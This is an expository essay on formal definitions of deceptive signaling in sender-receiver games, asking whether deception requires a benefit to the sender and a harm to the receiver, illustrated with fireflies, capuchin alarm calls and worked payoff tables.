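# Must deception benefit the sender and harm the receiver? Payoff conditions in formal definitions of deceptive signaling

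## Signaling games and the question of who gains and who loses

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Biologists, and philosophers who study animal communication, have looked for a definition that also applies to senders without intentions and receivers without beliefs. Formal definitions of deceptive signaling instead use two quantities: the change a signal makes to the probabilities of states of the world, and the payoffs the sender and receiver get from the act that follows. In the best-known definition, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a signal is deceptive when it systematically misinforms the receiver, benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Researchers disagree about whether the benefit and the harm belong in the definition and about how to measure them.

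### Fireflies without intentions

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* fly in the evening, flashing in a pattern specific to their species. A female ready to mate answers from a perch, with a flash and a delay that are also specific to the species, and the male flies toward her. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, copy the answer and eat the males that come. Naturalists had already suspected this when *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (Lloyd 1965) reported the first field observations. Lloyd imitated male *Photinus* at night with a flashlight, and five times a *Photuris* female replied. One, in Virginia, flashed after 5.5 seconds, the same delay as females of the local *Photinus* species. Another, in Florida, answered twelve passing males within half an hour and dimmed her flash as they came nearer. After the last exchange, Lloyd switched on a light and found her holding and chewing the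 twelfth male.

Most hunts by *Photuris* females fail. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports captures in only 9 of 92 observations in a Mexican forest. The males often hung back for minutes, exchanging flashes with the female from less than a meter away. A female that catches a male gets a meal and lucibufagins, steroids that she cannot make herself and that protect her and her eggs from predators.

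Almost all researchers call this deception, though the female surely has no intentions about what the male believes, and it is doubtful that he believes anything. In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) set mental states aside because they want to know how natural selection makes signals honest or dishonest, and the costs and benefits of a false alarm should be the same whether or not the caller can form an intention. It can also be hard to tell whether monkeys and other primates make false calls intentionally, as Artiga and Paternotte (2017) point out in *Deception*, so a definition that requires intention leaves many of the interesting cases undecided. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, wants a theory that also applies to bacteria.

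Dropping the requirement of a false belief from the definition of deception has advantages even when the definition is applied to humans. A big bet in poker can work without convincing an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, if it raises enough doubt to make the opponent fold. Fallis and Lewis use this example in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* to argue that a shift in probabilities can be enough for deception, even without an outright belief.

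### The sender-receiver game

Nearly all of this work is based on a game that the philosopher David Lewis (not the Peter Lewis who writes with Don Fallis) introduced in 1969. The world is in one of several states (S1, S2, ...), each with a fixed prior probability. The sender observes the state and sends a signal (M1, M2, ...). The receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act (A1, A2, ...). Two payoff functions, one for the sender and one for the receiver, assign a number to every combination of state and act. In the simple version, a signal affects the payoffs only through the act the receiver chooses. David Lewis studied players with identical interests. Skyrms also considered players whose interests conflict, where the sender may benefit from the receiver's mistakes.

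A sender strategy specifies how often the sender sends each signal in each state, and a receiver strategy specifies which act the receiver takes after each signal. Fallis and Lewis call any pairing of the two a signaling system, even if it is not an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

No signal means anything by itself. M1 carries information only because the sender uses it more in some states than in others, and Bayes's rule gives the receiver's new probabilities:

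Pr(S | M) = Pr(S) × Pr(M | S) ÷ Pr(M)

Here Pr(M | S) is how often the sender sends M in state S, and Pr(M) is how often the sender sends M overall, the sum of Pr(S) × Pr(M | S) over all states. The receiver's best response is the act with the highest expected payoff under the new probabilities. An act's expected payoff is the sum, over all states, of the receiver's payoff for that act in each state times the probability of that state.

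Evolution or trial-and-error learning can bring a population of fireflies to the best response without any firefly calculating it, because acts with higher payoffs become more common. For animals, the payoff is fitness, the representation of an individual's genes in later generations. Fallis and Lewis assume throughout that the receiver makes the best response, so none of their examples of deception depends on a receiver who is foolish or ill-informed about the sender's habits.

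### A game with three states

Fallis and Lewis take Game 1 from Skyrms. It has three equally likely states. In the table, the columns are states, the rows are acts, and each cell lists the sender's payoff first.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A3 | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 0, 0 |

They illustrate the payoffs with a story in which the senders are females of a simple species and the receivers are males. A female is terrestrial (S1), amphibious (S2) or purely aquatic (S3). The male cannot see which she is, and he decides whether to mate on dry land (A1), in the water (A2) or on the beach (A3). If she is aquatic, only mating in the water works, and both prefer it. If she is terrestrial or amphibious, the beach is best for her, but he would do slightly better on dry land with a terrestrial female and in the water with an amphibious one.

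In Signaling System 1.1, the female sends M1 if she is terrestrial or amphibious and M2 if she is aquatic. M1 therefore rules out S3, the aquatic state, and leaves the other two states with probability 1/2 each. The male's expected payoff is then 1/2 × 10 = 5 on dry land, 5 in the water and 8 on the beach, so he goes to the beach. After M2, he is certain of S3 and goes to the water.

Signaling System 1.2 adds some noise. A terrestrial female sends M1 with probability 7/9 and M2 with probability 2/9. An amphibious female does the reverse, and an aquatic female always sends M3. It is roughly as if most terrestrial females called themselves terrestrial while two in nine called themselves amphibious, and the other way round. By Bayes's rule,

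Pr(S1 | M1) = (1/3 × 7/9) ÷ (1/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 2/9) = 7/9

and S2 gets the remaining 2/9. The male's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| What the male receives | Probabilities of S1, S2, S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 | A2 |
| M1 in System 1.1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 | A3 |
| M2 in System 1.1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | A2 |
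| M1 in System 1.2 | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 8 | A3 |
| M2 in System 1.2 | 2/9, 7/9, 0 | 2.2 | 7.8 | 8 | A3 |
| M3 in System 1.2 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | A2 |

The fractions are chosen so that M1 greatly raises the male's probability for S1 without changing what he does. Once he has ruled out S3, the beach gives him a certain payoff of 8, and dry land is better only if the probability of S1 exceeds 4/5. After M1, that probability is 7/9, which is just too low.

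Both systems are equilibria, because the female gets 10 in every state, the most the game offers, and the male is already making his best response. The two systems lead to the same act in every state, so the male's payoffs are also the same in both (8, 8 and 10). If only one of the systems contains deception, the difference cannot lie in their payoffs.

### Misinformation and misleading signals

Skyrms measures the information that a signal carries about a state by how far it moves the state's probability. The information in M about S is log2 (Pr(S | M) ÷ Pr(S)), which is positive if the signal makes S more likely, negative if it makes S less likely, and zero if it doesn't change the probability of S. Skyrms counts a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. The second condition alone would be enough. As Artiga and Paternotte note,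 probabilities add up to 1, so a signal that makes the true state less likely must make some false state more likely.

In System 1.1, M1 is misinformation by Skyrms's criterion when the female is amphibious, because it raises the probability of a false state, S1, from 1/3 to 1/2. It raises the probability of the true state, S2, by the same amount, so it carries about 0.58 bits in favor of each.

Fallis and Lewis think this cannot be right. In their example, a street performer has hidden a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so your probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). This is progress wherever the ball is, because you have ruled out one place. Yet one of the two remaining cups is also empty, and its probability has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. So the empty third cup has misinformed you, in Skyrms's sense, by the same shift that M1 produces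 in System 1.1. The same thing happens whenever evidence rules out one false state but leaves another possible.

Stranger results also occur. Suppose S1 is true and a piece of evidence moves the probabilities of S1, S2 and S3 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). This is misinformation because it raises the probability of S2, which is false. Evidence that then restores the original probabilities is also misinformation, because it raises the probability of S3. So is evidence that instead moves the probabilities from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), again because S3 becomes more probable. Yet the two steps from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) together raise the probability of the true state and lower the probabilities of both false ones.

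Fallis and Lewis use accuracy instead. A signal is misleading if it leaves the receiver's probabilities, taken as a whole, further from the truth than before. Philosophers who study how to measure accuracy disagree about the right formula, but under every formula they have proposed, (1/2, 1/2, 0) is more accurate than (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) when the ball is under the second cup. So showing that the third cup is empty does not mislead, and neither does M1 in System 1.1. With only two states, the two criteria give the same result, because the true state loses whatever probability the false one gains.

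System 1.2 does contain a misleading signal. When an amphibious female sends M1, the probability of the true state, S2, falls from 1/3 to 2/9 and that of S1 rises to 7/9. But the male also correctly rules out S3, so showing that he is worse informed on balance requires an argument. Fallis and Lewis compare both distributions with a third, (2/3, 1/3, 0). This third distribution is clearly more accurate than (7/9, 2/9, 0), because it gives the true state a higher probability and neither false state a higher one. It is also no more accurate than the original (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives the true state the same probability but divides the rest between two false states instead of assigning it all to one. So (7/9, 2/9, 0) is less accurate than the male's original distribution. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, checks a very similar shift, to (0.7, 0.3, 0), on three standard measures and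 finds that it reduces accuracy on all of them. M1 from a terrestrial female is neither misleading nor misinformation, because it raises the probability of the true state and lowers the probabilities of both others.

Measures of accuracy can disagree about whether a signal misleads. A reader's comment on the online essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes someone searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of witnesses point the searcher to it and one third point directly away from it. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says it is in the south. The searcher, who knows the proportions, now gives north a probability of 1/3, up from 1/4, and south 2/3, and walks the wrong way. The searcher's accuracy has improved on a measure that depends only on the probability given to the true state, but worsened on one that penalizes concentrating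 error on a single falsehood. Fallis and Lewis accept that such disagreements are an obstacle to giving necessary and sufficient conditions for being misled, but they expect the measures to agree in most cases.

The choice between the two notions matters for Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. Skyrms used a variant of Game 1 to argue against Kant that there are stable systems in which every signal deceives. Fallis (2015), in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, replied that these signals withhold information without misleading the receiver, since they merely fail to leave her as well informed as she could have been.

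The firefly case is harder for the accuracy view than the cup case. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an example in which a patch of forest holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes a male certain of a mate. When the first mimic flashes, his probability for a predator falls from 1/6 to 0 although a predator is present, and on any account he has been badly misled. But suppose mimicry becomes common and the males adapt. A flash now rules out the empty patch and leaves mate and predator at 2/3 and 1/3, the same ratio as before the flash. When a predator flashes, the male's probability for a predator therefore doubles. As with the empty cup, the signal is misinformation in Skyrms's sense, because it raises the probability of the false state "mate", but it improves accuracy.

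Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that once the mimicry is stable, the predator's flash is sneaky but not misleading, and so not deceptive. Others found this implausible. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett 2019) separates a signal's content from the information it carries, and determines content from the encounters in which sender and receiver have a common interest. For the flash, these are encounters with real *Photinus* females, so its content is "receptive female of your species". When a *Photuris* sends it, the signal is false, however well the males have adjusted to the risk. If its content were "receptive female or hungry predator", it could never be false, and by the same reasoning nobody could ever cry wolf. Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds, and *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers their own account of content, on which mimicry does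 mislead and deceive the receiver.

Whichever account of content is right, the change in probabilities alone does not distinguish the *Photuris* firefly from the street performer's cup. One obvious difference is that the female firefly eats because of what the male does next, while the cup gains nothing from anyone.

### Deception and mistakes

Payoff conditions also help distinguish deception from error, and their defenders rely most on this function. Searcy and Nowicki start from an older definition by the psychologist Robert Mitchell, in which deception occurs when a receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was the case, but X is not the case. Under this definition, an alarm call is deceptive if other animals flee in response when no predator is near. This holds even if the caller mistook a swaying branch for a snake and misled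 the others by accident, a problem that Mitchell himself recognized.

Artiga and Paternotte treat it as uncontroversial that any definition of deception must distinguish it from mistakes, a requirement they call the error condition. For humans, requiring an intention to mislead easily meets this condition. But that requirement excludes fireflies, and dropping it without a replacement means mistakes count as deception again.

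The usual solution is to require that the sender benefit. Skyrms and Barrett describe experiments in which researchers put pieces of banana on platforms near wild capuchin monkeys. Subordinate monkeys gave alarm calls with no predator present. Nearby dominant monkeys fled about 40 percent of the time, and when they did, the caller got more food in about 70 percent of cases. For the monkey that flees, this call is no different from one prompted by a swaying branch. But the food gives the caller a reason to repeat the false call, or allows learning and selection to favor it. Searcy and Nowicki therefore add to Mitchell's three clauses a requirement that the signaler benefit, and they call a misleading signal that brings no benefit an error. For Fallis and Lewis, the benefit plays the role that intention played in the traditional definition, by explaining why the misleading signal is no accident.

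A gain for the sender is one way to satisfy the error condition, but Artiga and Paternotte, among others, think it is the wrong way. The argument from accidents also gives no reason to require a loss for the receiver, because that loss does not explain why anyone sent the signal. So it is still an open question whether a definition of deception should require a gain for the sender, a loss for the receiver, both, or neither.

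Whether the sender gains and the receiver loses also depends on what their payoffs are compared with. When an amphibious female in System 1.2 sends M1, she gets 10 and the male gets 8. She gains and he loses compared with what would have happened if he had known her type or had received no signal. But neither gains or loses compared with what would have happened if she had sent M2, the most accurate signal available to her, because they would have gone to the same beach.

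## The view that deception needs both a gain for the sender and a loss for the receiver

In his 2010 book *Signals*, Skyrms is willing to follow biologists in calling it deception when a sender systematically sends misinformation that "benefits the sender at the expense of the receiver". In that passage, he doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the benefit and the expense. Fallis and Lewis explain that he uses the full-information baseline for both, which is what each player would get if the receiver knew the true state and acted on it.

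### Skyrms's definition, clause by clause

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, turned the definition into formal conditions, which Artiga and Paternotte restate. Let R(M) be the receiver's act after signal M, and B(S) the act that is best for the receiver in the true state S. Let u be the sender's payoff and v the receiver's. Sending M in S is deceptive if:

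- M carries misinformation;
- u(S, R(M)) > u(S, B(S)), so the sender gets more than if the receiver had known the state;
- v(S, R(M)) < v(S, B(S)), so the receiver gets less than if he had known it.

The word "systematically" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, which the inequalities express, every deceptive signal must benefit the sender and harm the receiver. On the looser reading, which Artiga and Paternotte also discuss, a deceptive signal could be harmless as long as it belonged to a pattern that regularly benefits senders and harms receivers.

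The table applies the conditions to four signals from Game 1, the mating game. Each payoff cell gives the actual payoff and then the payoff if the male had known the female's type.

| Signal | Probabilities of S1, S2, S3 afterwards | Female's payoff | Male's payoff | Deceptive for Skyrms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1.2: amphibious female (S2) sends M1 | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | 10 against 2 | 8 against 10 | Yes |
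| System 1.2: terrestrial female (S1) sends M1 | 7/9, 2/9, 0 | 10 against 2 | 8 against 10 | No |
| System 1.2: aquatic female (S3) sends M3 | 0, 0, 1 | 10 against 10 | 10 against 10 | No |
| System 1.1: amphibious female (S2) sends M1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 10 against 2 | 8 against 10 | Yes |

An amphibious female who sends M1 in System 1.2 meets all three conditions. A terrestrial female who sends the same signal fails only the misinformation condition, since she gains just as much and the male loses just as much. The misinformation condition is also why the signal in System 1.1 counts as deceptive, even though it only rules out, correctly, that the female is aquatic.

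### Weak and strong deception

Skyrms did not insist on the harm condition. He wrote that one could argue about whether to include it, but "I do not think that much hangs on the choice." According to *Altruistic Deception* (Birch 2019), Skyrms suggested that anyone who wants to mark the difference could call misinformation "weak deception" if it systematically benefits the sender and "strong deception" if the receiver also loses.

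With Skyrms's own baseline, requiring a loss for the receiver as well as a gain for the sender makes almost no difference. If the sender gets more than she would from B(S), the receiver's best act in state S, then the receiver must have done something else. That act gives him a lower payoff than B(S) unless two acts tie for best. Ties aside, every case of weak deception is therefore also a case of strong deception.

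A gain for the sender need not come with a loss for the receiver if the comparison is with receiving no signal. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao 2017) gives an example. Sender and receiver have identical payoffs, and the three states are equally likely, but the sender has only two signals. Because of this information bottleneck, she has to use one signal for two states.

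| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| A3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The sender serves both players best by sending M1 in S1 and S2, and M2 in S3. The receiver answers M1 with A1, which has an expected payoff of 5.5, and M2 with A3. Without any signal, he would always choose A3, for an average payoff of 4.

Suppose the state is S2. M1 raises the probability of S1, which is false, from 1/3 to 1/2, so it is misinformation in Skyrms's sense. Both players get 4, and without the signal both would have got 0. If misinformation and a gain for the sender were enough for deception, this would be deception, even though the sender is helping the receiver as much as two signals allow. The harm condition correctly rules this out because the receiver gains too. Skyrms's baseline also correctly rules it out, but because of the sender's payoff. Both players would have got 6 with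 full information, so the receiver counts as losing but the sender does not count as gaining.

Skyrms deliberately defines misinformation broadly, so a definition of deception must also distinguish a sender who has too few signals from one who exploits the receiver. Birch sees this as the main role of the payoff conditions.

It is less clear whether Skyrms's conditions draw that line in the right place. In both systems of Game 1, the male averages 8.7 and the female gets 10. Without signals, the male would always go to the water, and he would average 6.7 and she would average 4. Martínez objects that Skyrms judges signals one at a time, so a signal can count as manipulative even when it belongs to an arrangement that respects the interests of sender and receiver equally.

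### Signals with more than one use

*Animal Signals* (2003), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper, defines deception without mentioning information, so its definition relies more on the harm condition. The definition starts with a signal that occurs in more than one circumstance and always produces the same response. Receivers usually benefit from responding, but deception is possible when, in some other circumstance, the sender gains from the response and the receiver loses.

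The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, fits this view well. It gives false alarm calls that scare meerkats away from their prey, and then takes the food. Running from an alarm call is usually good for a meerkat, but when the drongo's call is false, the meerkat loses its food by running.

Birch points out that without the loss condition, any signal that sender and receiver use in two different circumstances, to the benefit of both, would count as deceptive. One could instead require that the signal be false, but then one has to establish what a drongo's call means. Birch believes that animal signals have false content only in special circumstances, and that biologists need a notion of deception that applies more widely. He therefore thinks Maynard Smith and Harper were right to avoid defining deception by content, although he rejects their loss condition.

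Exploiting a receiver and failing to tell him everything can both raise the probability of a false state. The best argument for requiring a loss to the receiver is that it offers a way to tell the two apart without a theory of meaning.

Marc Hauser's *Minding the Behaviour of Deception* (1997) also requires a loss to the receiver. Its definition is broad in a different way, since it includes preventing a receiver from becoming better informed. Many birds and mammals call when they find food, but an individual sometimes keeps quiet, for instance when others are unlikely to discover the food. Animals don't signal most of what they perceive, so a definition that allows silence to deceive needs some way to pick out the relevant silences. One way is to require that the receiver lose something, such as a meal.

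### Misuse in place of misinformation

McWhirter keeps both of Skyrms's payoff conditions and replaces misinformation with what he calls misuse. A receiver often knows how senders behave on average, but not how this particular sender behaves, so he makes his best response to the average. A sender can exploit this by departing from it. She misuses M in state S if

Pr(S | M from her) > Pr(S | M from the population)

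and if, for at least one false state S′,

Pr(S′ | M from the population) > Pr(S′ | M from her).

If the receiver knew that M came from her, he would give the true state a higher probability and some false state a lower one.

On this definition, whether System 1.2 contains deception depends on how the population produces its mixture of signals. If every female mixes M1 and M2 in the same proportions, nobody departs from the average and there is no misuse. But the population would produce the same mixture if seven females in nine sent M1 when terrestrial and M2 when amphibious, while the other two did the reverse. A female of the second kind who sends M1 is certain to be amphibious, whereas the probability for M1 senders in the whole population is only 2/9. She therefore misuses M1 when she is amphibious, and because she gets 10 instead of 2 while the male gets 8 instead of 10, she deceives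 him. Fallis and Lewis regard the uniform population as a counterexample to McWhirter, because its males are just as badly misled.

This view includes a harm condition because some misuse is helpful. Suppose M1 from the population moves the probabilities of S1, S2 and S3 from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), but one unusual sender never sends it in S3. M1 from her would justify (1/2, 1/2, 0). When she sends it in S1, she meets both inequalities for misuse, but she has used the signal more informatively than others do, and even a receiver who takes her for an average sender ends up closer to the truth. Fallis and Lewis, who devised the example, think it would be a stretch to call this deception even if she benefited. Birch makes the same point about a sender who has overcome a bottleneck that still limits everyone else. The harm condition excludes these cases if the receiver does no worse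 as a result.

McWhirter also argues against relying on harm alone. Michael Lachmann and Carl Bergstrom proposed in 2004 that a message is deceptive if its information has negative value for the receiver. This definition would count mistakes that hurt both sender and receiver as deception, so it would fail the error condition. McWhirter concludes that a definition must consider both players' interests. His dissertation under Skyrms, *Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, applies the resulting definition to begging chicks and to bluffing by stomatopods, or mantis shrimps.

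### False content and harm together

Unlike Maynard Smith and Harper, Shea and colleagues hold that deception occurs when a message has false content and induces the receiver to behave in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. If the receiver does not fall for the message, the sender has only attempted to deceive.

On this view, the content of a signal M is derived from payoffs. The definition requires that the system be at an equilibrium and that the receiver respond differently to M than to some other signal. Each player's baseline is the average payoff that player would get if the receiver took his best act without any signal. The content of M consists of the states in which the sender sends M and the receiver's response gives both players more than their baselines.

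Their example of genuine deception is a game in which males display to females. A quarter of the males are high quality. The male's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | She mates | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality male | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Low-quality male | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Displaying lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. At one equilibrium, all high-quality males and a third of low-quality males display, and females accept half of the males that display and none of the others. A display is then equally likely to come from either kind of male. A female who responds to displays this way gets an average payoff of 1.5 with high-quality males and 0.5 with low-quality ones. She can get 1 without any signal by always refusing. So the display means "high-quality male", and it is false when a low-quality male sends it. If she accepts him, he gets 1.5 instead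 of 1, even after the reduction for displaying, and she gets 0 instead of 1.

In Game 1, by contrast, the female averages 4 and the male 6.7 without a signal. After M1 in System 1.1, they get 10 and 8, whether she is terrestrial or amphibious. M1 therefore means "terrestrial or amphibious", which is always true, and Shea and colleagues conclude that the female strategically withholds information without deceiving anyone. The same calculation gives M1 the same true content in System 1.2. Their definition therefore excludes a signal that Skyrms and Fallis and Lewis all count as deceptive.

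Birch finds it puzzling that Shea and colleagues require harm at all. Theorists usually add a harm condition to narrow down deception without attributing false content, but Shea and colleagues already attribute it. He also notes that if false content alone were enough, their account would allow deception that benefits the receiver.

Shea and colleagues' bottleneck game suggests a reason to keep the harm condition on their account, although they do not give this argument. In S2, the response to M1 gives both players 4, which is no more than their no-signal average. The content of M1 is therefore only "S1", and M1 is false whenever the sender sends it in S2. (Shea and colleagues describe the display game as the first of their cases with false content, but their definition already yields it here.) If false content were enough for deception, the sender would be deceiving the receiver in S2, even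 though their interests are identical and the sender is giving him the best guidance that two signals permit. The harm condition excludes this case because the receiver would have got 0 in S2 without a signal.

The receiver's losses also help determine what a signal means. Skyrms and Barrett apply the method to fireflies. A male that is eaten is worse off than he would have been with no signal, so encounters with *Photuris* do not count toward the content of the flash. The flash therefore has the same content as it does on Skyrms and Barrett's own account.

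This way of assigning content gives a signal content only at an equilibrium, so no signal can count as deceptive under the definition while the signaling system is still changing. A definition that uses harm instead of content does not have this restriction.

### What a loss explains

Definitions with both payoff conditions also fit the cases that biologists usually begin with, such as the firefly that loses his life and the meerkat that loses its food. A lost meal is also easier to observe than a shift in probabilities. Artiga and Paternotte, who reject the conditions, describe them as mainstream in biology and name several definitions that include them. But the examples don't show that harm is necessary, because a definition that requires only misinformation and a gain for the sender covers them too. Some biologists, such as Searcy and Nowicki, define deception without the harm condition.

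Another argument is that losses explain why receivers resist deception. If an animal does worse by responding to a signal, selection or learning will favor responding less often or more cautiously. In the display game, females turn down half of the males that display, including high-quality ones. If more than a third of the low-quality males displayed, a display would come from a high-quality male less than half the time, and a female would do best to refuse every male that displayed. Low-quality males would then do worse by displaying than by not displaying. Deception can therefore limit its own spread by harming receivers, a pressure that is absent when the signal helps them.

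However, resistance can be slow or incomplete. Skyrms and Barrett note that in some species most alarm calls are false. Receivers may keep fleeing because ignoring a real predator is much worse than losing some food.

Mimicry shows how a signal's effects depend on whom it harms. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) contrasts harmless snakes that look like venomous coral snakes with monarch and viceroy butterflies, which resemble each other and both taste bad. The more harmless snakes there are, the less the pattern deters predators, so the coral snakes may do better by changing their appearance. Both butterfly species gain from their resemblance, because a predator that has tried one avoids the other, and selection favors keeping it. The contrast supports a receiver-harm condition only indirectly, because the coral snake is the model that the mimic copies, not the receiver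 of the signal.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed defining deception by this kind of instability. He counts a use of a signal as deceptive when it would undermine the sender's and receiver's current behavior if it became more common, rather than help maintain it. Fallis and Lewis reply with System 1.2. Even if every amphibious female sent M1, the male would still do best to take any female who sends it to the beach, where he is certain of 8. He loses 2 compared with knowing her type, but he cannot avoid that loss by ignoring her. The argument from resistance therefore supports a harm condition only if the receiver could avoid the harm by responding differently, and measuring harm against the full-information baseline does not guarantee that.

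## The view that the sender must gain but the receiver need not lose

Some researchers agree with Skyrms that the sender must benefit but do not require the receiver to lose. The biologists Searcy and Nowicki define animal deception this way, and Fallis and Lewis do the same for deception in signaling games.

### Searcy and Nowicki's definition

Searcy and Nowicki hold that deception occurs when all of the following are true:

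- A receiver registers Y, which comes from a signaler.
- The receiver's response benefits the signaler.
- The same response would be appropriate if Y meant X.
- X is not the case.

Let Y be an alarm call and X the presence of a predator. The receiver hears the call and runs, and the caller gets the food the receiver leaves behind. Running would be the right response if a predator were near, but there is no predator.

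Searcy and Nowicki are extending a definition by Mitchell, who was uneasy about the word "benefit". He thought people who say something benefits an animal usually mean only that they believe it is good for the animal. Searcy and Nowicki reply that fitness gives biologists a standard that doesn't depend on the observer and applies equally well to every organism.

The receiver's payoff matters only in defining an appropriate response, which is one that would benefit the receiver if X were true. The receiver's actual payoff from running when X is false makes no difference. A caller can therefore deceive a monkey that has already eaten its fill and loses nothing by running.

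Searcy and Nowicki expect receivers to benefit from a signal in the long run. They call a signal "honest on average" if receivers are better off, on average, taking account of it than ignoring it. If a signal did not meet this condition, receivers would evolve to ignore it and senders would have no reason to keep sending it. The condition must hold for signaling to persist, but any particular deceptive signal may help the animal that responds, harm it or make no difference.

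### Fallis and Lewis's definition

Fallis and Lewis also require that the sender gain but not that the receiver lose, though they define deception using probabilities, whereas Searcy and Nowicki use meaning. On Fallis and Lewis's definition, a sender deceives a receiver if she sends him a signal that misleads him and she benefits from misleading him.

They regard this as Skyrms's own view with the details corrected. They replace his notion of misinformation with a loss of accuracy, and they object to the full-information baseline he uses to measure the sender's benefit. The harm condition is the only part of his definition that they drop without replacing.

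### Why a loss explains nothing

Their main argument for dropping it starts from the error condition, which a definition that covers fireflies has to meet without mentioning intentions. Fallis had already given the argument in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception*, and it runs as follows:

1. Something other than an intention must explain why the sender sends the misleading signal.
2. A benefit to the sender can explain it. If a misleading signal pays, selection or learning will lead senders to repeat it.
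3. A loss to the receiver cannot. Apart from the meal that the female gets, nothing about a male firefly's death leads females to flash.
4. So a definition without intentions needs the sender-benefit condition, but it has no such need for the receiver-harm condition.

Fallis and Lewis consider this more important than their other reason, which is that a harm condition rules out white lies.

A simple model of learning, which they take from Skyrms, shows why the definition can omit the receiver's payoff. Each state has an urn of colored balls, with one color for each signal. When a state occurs, the sender draws a ball from its urn and sends the signal of that color. She then adds balls of that color if the payoff was good, or removes some if it was bad. A capuchin whose false alarms win pieces of banana gradually adds alarm-call balls to its "no predator" urn. How many it adds depends on how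 much banana it gets, not on what the other monkey loses. Those losses may make the other monkey slower to run next time, so that the caller gets less banana, but this would explain why false alarms become rarer, not why monkeys give them.

The receiver's loss and the sender's gain are sometimes the same thing. The capuchin gets the banana because the dominant monkey leaves it behind. The loss then helps explain the call, but only because it is the caller's gain, which the benefit condition already covers. Learning would favor the call just as strongly if the caller could get as much food without the other monkey losing any.

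A sender can benefit from a signal sent by mistake. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, describes a low-ranking male monkey that gives leopard alarms when a new male tries to join the group. The other monkeys run up trees, and the newcomer stays out. If the caller has only mistaken a bush for a leopard, this is not deception. Krstić explains that the benefit condition excludes such mistakes because it requires a systematic benefit, one that leads senders to keep sending the signal.

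Searcy and Nowicki's clauses do not include the word "systematic", so they count a lucky mistake as deception. Suppose the monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard happens to scare off a newcomer. The newcomer's response benefits the caller and would have been appropriate if there had been a leopard, but there is none. Fallis and Lewis avoid this by requiring a benefit that makes it no accident that the sender misleads. They concede that it would be better to say what deception is without explaining why it happens, but they think that isn't possible here, because only the explanation separates a deceptive signal from a merely misleading one.

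Fallis and Lewis's main example does not meet this requirement very well. In System 1.2 of the mating game, an amphibious female gets a payoff of 10 whether she sends M1, which misleads the male, or M2, which does not. Fallis and Lewis accept that evolution would therefore make M1 neither more nor less common. They rely instead on the system being an equilibrium, and point out that females who always revealed their type would average only 4.7.

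They also consider the objection that the misleading signals are an accident of history, since the population might just as well have ended up in System 1.1, where no signal misleads. They answer that many equilibria of this game contain misleading signals, including every mixture in which terrestrial females send M1 more than twice as often as amphibious females do and both frequencies are between 1/5 and 4/5. This shows that misleading equilibria are not an accident, but it doesn't show that misleading the male benefits a female more than keeping him uncertain would. A capuchin's false alarm is a clearer case, because a caller that kept quiet would often go without the food.

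### Can accuracy replace harm?

A loss to the receiver could belong in the definition even if it doesn't explain why senders signal. Fallis and Lewis keep the requirement that the signal mislead, which doesn't explain why anyone sends it either. The best argument for a harm condition was that it excludes senders who give the receiver useful but incomplete information, perhaps because they have too few signals.

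A definition that requires a loss of accuracy can exclude these cases without referring to payoffs. In the bottleneck game of Shea and colleagues, M1 shifts the receiver's probabilities exactly as the street performer's empty cup does, so it does not mislead and the sender does not deceive.

The result extends to any sender who always sends the same signal in the same state. By Bayes's rule, her signal M multiplies the probability of every state in which she sends it by the same factor, 1 ÷ Pr(M), and reduces the probability of every other state to zero. A receiver who knows her strategy can therefore use the signal only to rule out false states, however few signals the sender has.

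Searcy and Nowicki come to a similar conclusion about silence. They imagine an animal that calls when it finds more food than it can eat and keeps quiet about smaller finds. The others would benefit from hearing about the small finds too. But the call still reliably indicates a large find, and the animal breaks no convention by keeping quiet about a small one.

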